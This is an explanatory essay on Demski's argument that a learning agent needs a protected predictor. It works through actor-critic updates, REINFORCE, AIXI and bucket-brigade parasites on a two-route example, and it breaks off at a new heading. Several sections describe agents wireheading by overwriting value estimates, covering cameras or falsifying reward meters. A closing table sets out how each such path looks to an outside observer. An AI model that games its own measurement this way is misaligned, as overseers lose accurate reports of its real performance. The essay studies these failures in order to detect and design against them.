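# Protecting an agent's learning from its own goals

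## The claim that a learning agent needs a part it cannot manipulate

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives some measure of how well it is doing. A learning agent uses that measure to change how it chooses actions. Many such agents contain two learners, one that acts and one that makes predictions, which determine which actions the agent will repeat. This works as long as the predictions are accurate. If the agent can manipulate them to make its own actions look good, it stops learning to do the task.

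In 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, argued that the predicting part seems to need protection from the rest of the agent. His argument depends on exactly how the two learners work together.

### How an actor learns from a critic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, a number it receives after it acts. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and usually gives each available action a probability. A learning update is a small change to the agent's internal numbers in the direction that the latest feedback indicates.

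Learning from reward alone is difficult because the reward for an action may arrive long after the action. Many agents therefore keep a running estimate of the reward still to come. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called the actor, and the part that estimates future reward is called the critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this division to Barto and colleagues, who used a two-part system to balance a pole in 1983. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same pair at the core of PPO, SAC and many other modern algorithms.

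The critic learns from its own mistakes. Say it values the present situation s at V(s). The agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, which the critic values at V(s′). The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what lies further off. A positive error means that things went better than the critic expected, and the update raises V(s) by a fraction α of the error. The actor learns from the same number. It makes the action it has just taken more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. Of the three terms in the error, only r comes from outside. The other two are the critic's own estimates.

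Suppose an agent travels each day by route A, which brings a reward of 0.8, or by route B, which brings 0.3. It starts by choosing each route half the time, and it keeps an estimate of each route's value. Each day is independent of the others, so there is no later situation to value, and the prediction error is the day's reward minus the estimate. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.1. The first trip on A produces an error of 0.8 and raises A's estimate to 0.08. The second produces an error of 0.72 and raises it to 0.152. After twenty trips on A, its estimate is about 0.70 and still rising towards 0.8, while B's estimate rises towards 0.3 as the agent takes that route.

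Once the estimates have settled, the actor can learn from them. In the one-step version in the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), the critic predicts the reward of the chosen option, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the reward expected before choosing. The difference is the option's advantage. *Mean Actor Critic* (2017) describes a common baseline, the average of the estimates weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For the two routes that is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so A has an advantage of +0.25 and B of −0.25. If the actor keeps a preference score for each route and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, one update with a learning rate of 1 raises the chance of taking A from 50 to about 56 per cent. This happens whichever route the agent took that day, because a trip on A counts as better than average and a trip on B as worse. Over many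 days the agent comes to take A almost always.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether a bad critic can make the actor worse. With two routes, it plainly can. If B's estimate is somehow 0.9, the baseline becomes 0.85, B gets an advantage of +0.05, and the actor shifts towards B, the worse route. An innocent error like this doesn't last, because each trip on B brings a reward of 0.3 and lowers the estimate. After two trips it is 0.786, already below A's. The error is dangerous when the agent's own behaviour keeps restoring it.

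Such conduct can be self-reinforcing. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the post that contains his claim, Demski explains that the method marks an action as good when expected value rises after it. The actor's update ignores what caused the rise. An action that merely inflates the critic's estimate is reinforced just as much as one that improves the agent's prospects, provided that the calculation uses the inflated estimate.

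### From quarrelling subsystems to a protected part

Demski had already sketched the problem in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which surveys what goes wrong with theories of rational action when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is made of parts, and the parts can work against each other. The paper describes a deliberately crude design in which an epistemic subsystem aims only at accurate beliefs and an instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the instrumental subsystem is far more capable, it may try to deceive the epistemic one. A footnote adds that an epistemic subsystem that grows too strong might also lead to bad outcomes.

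Demski and Garrabrant called this a straw design and conceded that it is "not particularly realistic" to treat the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. They still concluded from it that a design should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. They compared the problem to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. Training can fail if one network becomes too strong, because there is then no useful signal left to learn from. The version on MIRI's blog advises designers to aim for a unified system that does not work against itself.

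Demski's post *The Credit Assignment Problem* asks how any system can use feedback to improve its strategy. It concludes that learning to act seems to need two layers, a lower one that learns to predict and an upper one that learns a policy from the lower layer's estimates. Demski attributes this to a "gradient gap". A predictor can learn from an observation how to improve, but an actor cannot learn from a reward what its other options would have brought. On this view, the lower layer has to be "incorruptible", so practical aims must not influence it, even though an agent would have good practical reasons to decide which things are worth predicting and how much computation to spend on them.

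His warning example comes from classifier systems, collections of small rules that John Holland began to study in the 1970s. Under a scheme known as the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good output passed reward back to the rules that had activated it. A rule could become a parasite by activating useful rules and collecting reward while contributing nothing itself. The example shows that a faulty way of passing on credit can ruin learning, but the comparison is limited because the parasites exploited how reward was passed on, and no part of those systems had to falsify a belief.

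Demski labelled the post "slightly crazy" and introduced the part containing the two-layer argument as intuitive and conjectural. He also speculated that every way of learning to act leaves the agent short-sighted in some respect, but said he did not believe this with high probability.

The post also dramatised the agent's reasoning somewhat, as the earlier sketch had. Its agent looks at the world and asks how to maximise utility, then looks at its beliefs and asks how to maximise accuracy, which makes it two agents. A commenter objected that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase accuracy, and does not search through possible ways of becoming accurate.

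Demski agreed that he had overdramatised, and he stated the claim most clearly in his reply. An agent sits on top of machinery that is not itself an agent. This machinery optimises only in a loose sense, because it follows a gradient, making small changes that improve its predictions, and does not plan ahead. The agent seemingly needs this machinery to be a protected part that the agent as a whole cannot freely manipulate. If it could, it would corrupt the learning of its own policy by wireheading.

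This claim is better than the one about two agents in conflict because it holds despite the caveat in *Embedded Agency*. It doesn't require the actor to want to deceive anybody, only that inflated estimates reinforce the actions that inflate them. The word "freely" also matters because it allows for some influence. Demski suggested that people may manage with a messy compromise, in which they can bias their beliefs but cannot simply choose them. The post also raises the separate problem of whether an agent that can redesign itself would leave such a part in place.

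### What "myopic" means

Demski describes the protected machinery as myopic, meaning that the predictor improves on each case taken alone, without regard to effects on later cases or on the world it is predicting. *Partial Agency*, an earlier post in the same series, gives the example of a neural network that learns to answer questions and could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Ordinary training does not specially favour this trick. It attributes the loss on the first question to whatever produced the poor answer, without crediting it for the gain on the later question. The network may forgo some accuracy as a result, but Demski thinks a designer should want this, because the aim is to make the predictions fit the world rather than to make the world fit the predictions.

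Suppose route B's rewards were erratic and route A's perfectly steady. A predictor optimizing its long-run accuracy might understate B's rewards to keep the agent on A, where every day's reward is easy to predict. A myopic update only compares the estimate for the route just travelled with that day's reward, so it treats understating B as an error.

A critic can be myopic in this sense even if it estimates all of an agent's future reward. Myopia depends on whether the learning process credits the critic for making the future more predictable, not on how far ahead the critic predicts.

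### Interference with the sensor and interference with beliefs

The word wireheading goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use the term for agents that manipulate the apparatus measuring their reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. They treat it as one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward.

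The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and has separate names for deceiving the sensors and for altering the reward function. Demski's claim depends on a broader sense, in which an agent wireheads whenever it raises its measured success by interfering with the measurement. Falsifying a critic's estimate counts as wireheading in this sense, because the estimate is part of how the agent measures its success.

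A cleaning robot, the running example in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), shows how the places where an agent can interfere differ. If the robot loses reward whenever its camera shows dirt, it can avoid the loss by covering its camera. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Covering the camera gives the robot no reason to believe that the dirt has gone, so it would no longer increase the reward.

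But the robot now has a reason to tamper with its own beliefs. Majha and colleagues point out that a robot able to inspect its own memory could overwrite the stored belief with whichever one earns the most reward. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always reaches the most rewarding conclusion. Perfect reasoning would not prevent the overwriting, since a robot that weighs evidence flawlessly can still edit the stored result. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) reached a compatible conclusion. They formalized Hibbard's argument and then constructed an agent whose goal refers to its model of the world and which still deludes itself.

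The evidence is stronger for interference with rewards and observations than for interference with beliefs. Majha and colleagues simulated agents in a small grid where a blue tile replaced the reward signal, the reward function or the agent's observations with the most rewarding alternative. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently wireheaded. The agents in these simulations could not alter their beliefs, so that part of the taxonomy is supported only by reasoning about diagrams.

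In the two-route example, an agent that interferes with the sensor takes route B and tampers with the meter so that a reward of 0.3 registers as 1. The critic receives readings of 1 and learns an estimate close to 1, which correctly predicts what the meter will show. An agent that interferes with its value estimates instead leaves the meter alone and overwrites the estimate for B with 1. That estimate is wrong, and any trip on B would expose the error if the agent let the correction stand.

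A protected predictor guards against the agent overwriting the estimate, but not against it falsifying the meter. It may even make matters worse, since an incorruptible critic that reads a falsified meter will correctly predict that tampering leads to higher readings, and the actor will learn to tamper. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for an agent whose programmers press a button when they approve of its behaviour. Seizing the button is a better way to maximise reward than working out what the programmers want, and an agent with accurate beliefs is well placed to notice this.

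## Deciding whether learning to act requires a separate predictor

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues from the gradient gap that an agent cannot learn to act without a predictor. If it could, a designer could leave the predictor out and would have nothing to protect.

### The gradient gap

On Demski's account, a system can learn only if it has an update that will more likely than not improve it. Prediction provides such an update with every observation, as the critic's prediction errors did for the two routes. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over several hypotheses and, after each observation, gives more weight to those that made the observation likely. Neither the critic nor the Bayesian learner needs to be told separately what it should have predicted, because the observation is the right answer.

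An agent often can't tell from a reward which action earned it. In Demski's example, an action at step 12 pays off at step 32, and many actions in between could equally have earned the reward. Even when it is obvious which action did, the agent doesn't find out what the alternatives would have brought. Suppose it takes route B and receives 0.3. That is a poor result if route A would have brought 0.8, but a good one if A would have brought 0.1. Demski similarly asks whether a company that has earned 100K in a quarter should reward or punish its chief executive.

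Demski puts a layer that learns to predict beneath the layer that learns to act, because the actor has to get its update from something that already has one.

The argument concerns online learning, in which an agent learns during a single continuous stream of experience. In offline learning, a designer can run one fixed version of the whole system, add up its reward, do the same for a different version and keep the better one. The designer can therefore optimise total reward directly, and Demski accepts that no gap arises in this case.

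### What a critic or a world model supplies

A critic addresses both difficulties. The agent no longer has to wait until step 32, because a good action at step 12 should raise the critic's estimate immediately. The estimates also substitute for the missing comparison, as they did when a trip on B counted as worse than average.

A world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to each action, can supply more information about why a result occurred. Demski describes a company whose profits fall. Its managers can usually tell whether sales dropped or production costs rose, and which part of the business was responsible. If the cause was a recession, they may rightly change nothing. They could not have learned any of this from the profit figure alone.

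Researchers usually classify actor-critic learning as "model-free" because no part of it has to predict observations. Demski thinks this label obscures the important point that the critic still learns to predict, even if it predicts only expected reward.

### What "model-free" methods still depend on

Some methods also do without a critic. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes direct policy search as the most ambitious form of control without models. This method learns a policy from episodes of experience without using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one situation to the value of the next.

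Demski replies that such methods still assume a lot. Many need a simulator that can run the same policy repeatedly, which he calls cheating because the designer has given the learner a good model of its environment. Most also divide experience into episodes, which are stretches of time, such as one game of chess, whose rewards depend only on the actions taken within them. An animal can't divide its life into unrelated pieces. Methods that avoid episodes tend to need ergodicity instead, which means roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same situations and the effects of the agent's earlier actions eventually fade.

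These are substantial assumptions, but calling them "models" makes the word too broad for this question. The boundary between two chess games is a fixed feature of the training set-up. It doesn't estimate anything, so the actor has no estimate to inflate. If every assumption about how rewards relate to actions counts as a model, all learning requires a model, but it doesn't follow that all learning requires a protected predictor. The argument for protection applies only to a predictor that the agent learns and that its own conduct could bias.

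### REINFORCE on the two routes

In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the argument by citing REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a policy directly to raise expected reward. Shah suggested that it learns on one level, and that critics only reduce how much experience it needs.

The two routes make it possible to check this by hand. Let p be the probability of taking A, and let one number θ, called a logit, determine it through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the agent takes each route half the time. After each day REINFORCE changes θ by

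Δθ = reward × ∂ log(probability of the route taken)/∂θ

with a learning rate of 1. The derivative is 1 − p after a trip on A and −p after a trip on B, so at the start it is +0.5 or −0.5. A day on A therefore moves the logit by 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40, and a day on B moves it by 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15.

The update after a B day goes the wrong way. The agent has taken the worse route, and because the reward was positive, REINFORCE makes that route more likely. But the pull towards A is stronger. With equal numbers of A days and B days, the average is (0.40 − 0.15)/2 = +0.125, which is exactly the rate at which expected reward rises with θ. At any other value of p the average is 0.5p(1 − p), which is positive as long as the agent sometimes takes each route. One average update raises the chance of taking A from 50 to about 53 per cent. (The earlier example reached 56 because it moved two preference scores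 in opposite directions.)

The agent never estimates what either route is worth, and it never learns what reward the other route would have brought that day. It doesn't need to compare the routes directly, because a larger reward reinforces the chosen route more strongly, and over many days these effects add up to a comparison.

If we subtract a baseline of 0.55, the average reward, before each update, a day on A gives (0.8 − 0.55) × 0.5 = +0.125, and a day on B gives (0.3 − 0.55) × (−0.5) = +0.125. Every day now moves the logit in the right direction by the right amount. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, state the general rule that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the update's variance. The table adds two less convenient cases.

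| Set-up | Update after an A day | Update after a B day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.125 |
| Baseline of 0.55 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Baseline of 0.9 | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.125 |
| No baseline, 10 added to every reward | +5.40 | −5.15 | +0.125 |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which route is better, but it makes the updates spread about 19 times as widely around the same average. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so the agent would need roughly 370 times as many days to find the right direction equally reliably. In practice, that could prevent it from learning. The predictor is very useful here because it removes noise, but learning is possible without it.

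A predictor used only as a baseline needs much less protection than one whose estimates replace rewards, as the row with a baseline of 0.9 illustrates. When the actor learned from a critic's estimate that B was worth 0.9, it shifted towards B. With REINFORCE, a false baseline of 0.9 still leaves the average update pointing towards A, because the error is the same whichever route the agent takes. This holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen and the rewards are genuine. A wildly wrong baseline would still slow learning, just as adding 10 to the rewards does.

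### Learning without episodes

Each day in the two-route example is a separate episode, so the calculation doesn't yet answer Demski. His first reply to Shah was that REINFORCE solves the problem of delayed reward bluntly, by crediting every reward in an episode to the actions in that episode. Without episode boundaries, REINFORCE would never reach the point at which it learns.

Shah then proposed a version without boundaries. Whenever a reward arrives, the agent reinforces all its earlier actions, with a weight that decays for older ones. Demski at first called this a fixed and rather bad model, since it assumes that actions matter most for the rewards that closely follow them. He then changed his mind, reasoning that an unavoidable punishment makes the actions before it less likely, but unearned rewards make the same actions more likely, so these mistakes should cancel in the long run.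 He now preferred to interpret the decay as a measure of how much the system values distant rewards. On that interpretation, he wrote, REINFORCE closes the gradient gap, and he called it "a plausible counterexample". He still suspected that this might depend on some property of the environment, such as ergodicity, but said he didn't know the details.

Shah had doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about his version, but Baxter and Bartlett had already analysed an algorithm of this kind. It keeps a running trace z of how the policy's parameters affected recent choices, updates it by

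z ← βz + ∂ log(probability of the latest action)/∂θ

and averages the product of reward and trace. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit fades. If β is 0.9, Demski's action at step 12 gets about an eighth of the full weight when the payoff comes at step 32. If β is 0.99, it gets about four-fifths.

Baxter and Bartlett proved that for a fixed policy this average converges to an approximation of the gradient of long-run average reward, which becomes exact as β approaches 1. The approximation is good once 1/(1 − β) exceeds the environment's mixing time, roughly the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the current one. The companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), stresses that the algorithm needs only a single run of experience and no knowledge of how the environment moves from one state to another. The drawback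 of a larger β is higher variance, which the paper gives as proportional to 1/(1 − β)², so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the variance by a hundred.

This confirms part of Demski's remaining doubt. The proof requires that the share of time the agent spends in each situation settles to the same values wherever it starts. An environment in which one wrong turn permanently destroys the car doesn't generally meet this requirement. In the revised text of his post, Demski adds that in the real world these shares may settle so slowly that the guarantee would take effect only long after it mattered. However, the proof doesn't show that learning fails when the requirement isn't met.

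His reading of the decay as a preference for nearer rewards is only approximately right. Baxter and Bartlett show that the estimate is not the gradient of expected discounted reward, because it leaves out the policy's effect on how often each situation comes up. This omission becomes negligible as β approaches 1, so the counterexample still holds. But β is better understood as a compromise between bias and noise than as a description of what the agent wants.

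Adding a critic does not remove these difficulties. Shah thought that actor-critic methods without episodes also lacked interesting guarantees. Baxter and Bartlett avoided value functions because a policy that simply follows an approximate value function can be worse than the policy it replaces, by as much as the largest error in the approximation. A learned critic therefore reduces some noise at the risk of introducing a systematic error.

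### Evolution, incomplete hypotheses and active inference

Demski himself raised evolution as another counterexample, since it shapes behaviour without predicting anything. Genomes that leave more descendants become more common, so the update comes from actual reproduction. Evolution doesn't need episodes either, since a grandparent's care can increase the number of descendants generations later.

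His first reply is that engineers who run artificial evolution have to decide which candidates survive, as animal breeders do, which again raises the question of where the update comes from. His second is that an animal can't use natural selection to learn during its own life, because selection works through death. Shah objected to the first reply that researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume a good reward function anyway, and total reward can then play the role that offspring play in nature. Shah seems right. The second reply is stronger, but it only limits the counterexample. Selection among whole policies is still a way of learning to act without a predictor, though it requires many lives or trials.

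Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, questioned the separation between accuracy and utility. In her framework, a hypothesis can be incomplete, meaning it allows a set of possible environments instead of describing one. The rule for updating such beliefs depends on the agent's utility function and, in some sense, even on its policy. If this is the right way to learn from incomplete hypotheses, Demski's picture of a goal-free predictor beneath a goal-driven actor can't hold in general.

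The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the case for protecting beliefs. In Kosoy's framework, the utility function affects beliefs through a fixed mathematical rule, so the agent can't choose whichever belief would make its conduct look best. A machine that implemented the rule would still go wrong if its actor could overwrite the result. The framework shows only that protecting beliefs doesn't require keeping every trace of the agent's goals out of them.

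According to active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, belief and action both work by minimising prediction error. The brain can correct a prediction, or it can move the body until a strongly held prediction comes true. Reaching for a cup begins with a prediction that the hand will be at the cup, and the muscles then move the hand until the prediction is correct.

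A commenter offered this theory to Demski as an example of a single update process, where he had claimed there must be two. He agreed that it at least attempts to cross the gradient gap, but said it seemed to obscure the problem more than solve it, though he wasn't sure. He had good reason to hesitate. An agent that "predicts" it will receive 0.8 each day will look for a way to make this true, but something must first fix that prediction, and the agent still has to learn that route A fulfils it. Defenders of the theory acknowledge that the difficulty becomes acquiring the right expectations. If these come from ordinary predictive learning plus built-in targets, a single mechanism is still doing the two jobs Demski distinguished.

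### AIXI and Optimal Direct Policy Search

Idealised agents allow a comparison that ignores limits on computing power. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard example of learning with a model. It starts with a weight for every environment that a computer program could describe, adjusts the weights as observations come in, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No real computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward, averaged over all these environments with the starting weights.

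AIXI needs neither episodes nor ergodicity, which Demski considers the great advantage of learning with a model. But he also points out that its optimality is close to trivial, because the agent is judged by the same beliefs it used to choose its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a bad case in which AIXI starts with a "dogmatic" prior, a strong belief that departing from a particular policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy brings a tolerable reward, AIXI may never depart from it.

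In the two-route example, suppose the agent starts on B and gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a single trip on A would end all future reward, and 0.1 to the truth. Staying on B brings 0.3 a day, while switching to A has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a day, so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict 0.3 for every trip on B, so the agent never learns which is true. It predicts everything it sees perfectly, yet takes the worse route for the rest of its existence. Even with an uncorrupted predictor, then, an agent has to try different actions to learn how to act.

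*Optimal Direct Policy Search*, by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, presents a counterpart to AIXI that doesn't model the environment. They assume that some computer program describes the best policy, whereas AIXI assumes that one describes the environment. Their algorithm lists all programs and works in rounds. In each round it tries N programs as policies, runs each for E episodes, and then uses the one with the best average score for X episodes. N, E and X all grow without limit, as does the computing time for each program. E grows faster than N, so that lucky scores become rare, and X grows faster than N × E, so that the share of time spent on trials shrinks to zero. They prove that the average result converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve.

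Demski called the method "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI. He said it cuts experience into longer and longer episodes, but the published algorithm keeps the task's own episodes and runs more of them. His main point still holds, because the proof requires every policy's episodes to end within a reasonable time, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber equate this requirement with ergodicity. They also say they don't consider the algorithm practical.

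Their experiment does show that searching for a policy directly is a sensible choice when the policy is much simpler to write down than the value of every state, as it was here. The agent moved through a grid of 48 states towards an exit. It saw a single bit at each step, and its actions had the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. To make the search feasible, the experiment replaced general programs with simple tables that map recent observations to actions. The best policy depended on only the last three observations and was the 128th on the list, so the search first included it in the thirteenth round. Performance was stable by about the twentieth. In the early rounds, when each candidate had few trials, the winning score was far higher than what the chosen policy then achieved. This happened because the system picked the highest of many noisy scores, not because any part of it had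 manipulated them.

Demski thought an older idea of Schmidhuber's was more promising. In that scheme, the policy decides when to evaluate its recent changes, and the agent undoes them if average reward has fallen below its lifetime average. This avoids fixed episodes, but Demski found it easy to break. If the environment subtracts the elapsed time from every reward, each period looks worse than the past, and the agent keeps undoing whatever it learns. AIXI would instead learn that rewards fall with time. A policy that chooses when it is evaluated also seems free to postpone a bad evaluation, so leaving out the predictor doesn't remove every opportunity for manipulation.

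In 2019 Demski was still asking whether there could be an "AIXI of model-free learning". Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, offer a candidate, AIQI. It has no model of the environment and doesn't plan. For each available action it predicts its own total reward over a fixed number of coming steps, then picks the action with the highest prediction, though it occasionally acts at random. It waits until enough steps have passed to know the total, then learns from the completed record without trying to work out which action earned which reward.

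Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays within any margin the designer chooses in advance. The proof doesn't require episodes or ergodicity. AIXI cannot meet this guarantee for small margins, because no deterministic agent can. But the guarantee doesn't cover damage the agent does while exploring, because the shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation. An agent that wrecked its car only has to do as well as possible without one. The proof also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards, which is the kind of assumption Demski wanted to avoid.

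AIQI shows that a general agent can do without a world model, but it still predicts future reward. That prediction is a critic in the terms used here, so AIQI fits Demski's view that acting well depends on predicting something. Kim and Lee leave universal agents based on policy search to future work. They also show that, without a world model, AIQI can misjudge actions when it learns from a record of somebody else's behaviour, because it values each action as if that behaviour would continue. If the previous driver always took route A and then missed the exit, AIQI would avoid A, even though it could take the exit itself. AIXI, which has a world model, learns to act optimally from such a record whenever any agent can.

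### The version of the claim that survives

Learning to act does not strictly require a separate predictor. REINFORCE improves a policy without estimating the value of anything, and Optimal Direct Policy Search converges on the best computable policy by comparing the average scores of whole policies. Demski concedes most of this in the revised post, granting that policy-gradient methods lessen the difficulties behind the gradient gap, though their updates are noisier and they apparently assume ergodicity.

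The remaining advantages of a separate predictor are efficiency and generality, and they are largest for an agent with a single life, delayed rewards and mistakes it can't undo. A critic can save such an agent a great many trials. A world model can also let it judge actions it has never taken, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber note that the same model can serve new goals in the same environment. These advantages don't hold for every task, because learning a model takes a lot of experience and some tasks have a simple best policy in a complicated world. Still, they are large enough that most designers of capable agents will want a predictor.

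The case for protecting the predictor depends on how the actor uses it. If the actor learns from real rewards and uses the predictor only as a baseline, corrupted predictions mostly slow learning. If the actor learns from the predictions themselves, as in most actor-critic systems, corrupted predictions can teach it the wrong behaviour, and Demski's warning fully applies. A designer could avoid that danger by training on rewards alone and accepting slower learning, but the agent might still tamper with how its rewards are measured.

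## Finding the ways an agent's goals can corrupt its learning

A designer who lets an actor learn from a predictor has to find out how the actor could affect the predictions. In the actor-critic method, the actor's update depends on the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), so the designer starts by asking where each quantity in the formula comes from. The reward r comes from a sensor, or from a program that scores the sensor's reading. The two values come from stored numbers, which earlier updates produced from earlier rewards and observations. The formula is code in a machine's memory. The designer traces each of these back to something the agent can change or something it can't.

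At each point, a designer needs to check whether the actor's actions or training updates can change the quantity, and whether that change would raise the number the actor learns to raise. Majha and colleagues do this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from an action to everything it can affect. An agent can gain reward by falsifying its camera image if a program calculates the reward from that image, but not if the world delivers the reward directly. A harmless path can therefore become dangerous when a designer changes the source of the reward, even if the camera stays the same.

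The paths fall into four groups, which look different to an observer who can check the agent's real results.

| Path | What the agent's goals corrupt | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Writing value estimates | The stored numbers that the actor learns from | The estimates are high, and real rewards keep falling short of them |
| Shared training signal | The predictor, through updates meant for the actor | Predictions drift in a flattering direction, and warnings become rarer while the events themselves do not |
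| Control of inputs | Observations or reward readings on their way to the predictor | Predictions match the readings, but an independent measurement disagrees with both |
| Direct modification | The agent's code or memory | The agent's records may all agree, and only a comparison with an outside copy or with real results reveals the change |

### Writing the value estimates

With true estimates, routes A and B had advantages of +0.25 and −0.25. Suppose the agent can write its own estimates and enters 1.0 for both routes. The baseline also becomes 1.0, so both advantages are zero and the actor stops learning. The agent keeps taking each route half the time and earns a true average of 0.55 a day, while its estimate is 1.0.

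Writing a false estimate of 1.0 only for route B does more damage. The baseline becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9, which gives A an advantage of −0.1 and B an advantage of +0.1. A single update lowers the chance of taking A from 50 to about 47.5 per cent. If the false estimate stays, the agent ends up taking B almost every day and earns about 0.3, less than it earned by choosing at random.

Trips on B still correct the estimate, as they would correct an accidental error, but at the same learning rate of 0.1 it takes four trips to bring it from 1.0 to below A's 0.8. The agent can therefore keep B's estimate above A's by rewriting it every three trips. A designer who looked at the memory between rewrites might find 0.87, which doesn't look suspicious.

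The prediction errors are more revealing. When both estimates are 1.0, every trip on A falls short by 0.2 and every trip on B by 0.7, an average shortfall of 0.45. A new critic can also err in one direction for a while, but its errors shrink with experience. Errors that keep the same sign and don't shrink suggest that something is restoring the estimates. This check requires a genuine log of rewards, so it can't detect an agent that also falsifies the meter.

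An actor can learn by accident to overwrite its critic's values. Suppose it is in a situation that the critic values at 0.55, and it happens to take an action that brings no reward but overwrites the value of the next situation with 1.0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.55 = +0.35, which reinforces the action. A language model that trains on its own grades of its answers could similarly learn to inflate those grades.

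### Parasites in the bucket brigade

Corruption can also enter through the way a system divides credit among its parts, as in the bucket brigade, whose parasites served as Demski's warning example. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes each rule as a middleman in an economy. A rule has a condition, a message it posts when it acts, and a strength, which serves as its money. Rules whose conditions hold bid a fraction of their strength, such as an eighth, and the highest bidders act. Each of them pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and on the next step collects payment from the rules it triggers. When the environment pays out, all the rules active at that moment share the payoff equally.

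Each time a successful chain of rules repeats, money moves one link further back along it, so a rule that sets up a later success eventually earns money from it. No part of the system needs to record the whole sequence.

Holland saw that one rule might "parasitize" another by sending the message that triggers a useful rule without bringing about the state of the world that the useful rule also needs. He argued that the parasite would go broke, because the useful rule would often fail to act and the parasite would then get nothing back for its bid. He mentioned but left aside a "more interesting case", in which the parasite is active together with a rule that does bring about the needed state.

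Suppose a useful rule gives its suppliers a total of 10 units of strength each time it acts, and each supplier bids an eighth of its own strength. A single supplier receives all 10, so its strength settles at 80, where its bid equals what it receives. If a parasite sends the same message at the same moment, each of the two receives 5 and settles at 40. The parasite is now as strong as the real supplier, whose bid has fallen from 10 to 5, and a worse rule may outbid the real supplier.

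In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue that when many rules are active at once, a shared payoff lets any of them profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its own action made things worse. Their alternative, Hayek, requires that everything be owned by some program, that trades be voluntary and that every payment go to another program. The programs bid for the whole world in a series of auctions. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward and sells the world to the next winner. An idle program can't profit by buying just before a useful one, because it would have to outbid the useful program and would then receive only the lower bid.

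Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on Blocks World, where a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed eight at most. When they broke the economic rules, parasites could succeed again. In runs where money could appear from nowhere, the system exploited whatever created it and left the hard problems unsolved. In other runs they picked auction winners at random, with probability proportional to their bids, and the system never got beyond six blocks. These control runs are better evidence than the history of classifier systems because they change one feature of a system that otherwise works.

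*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces a series of such repairs, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's requirement that credit be conserved to Baum's property rights and later changes to the auction. Stewart Wilson took a different approach in 1995 with XCS, a classifier system that rates a rule only by how accurately it predicts the consequences of following it. This is close to Demski's later advice to train the lower layer for accuracy.

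Payments between the parts of a system are in use again. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bid for the right to act, and each winner pays the one before it. In the best run, the agents, each restricted to short outputs and a special role, rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The mean across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent of a single unrestricted agent built on the same model. Auditors of such a system should trace the payments as carefully as the predictions.

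### One error signal for a whole brain

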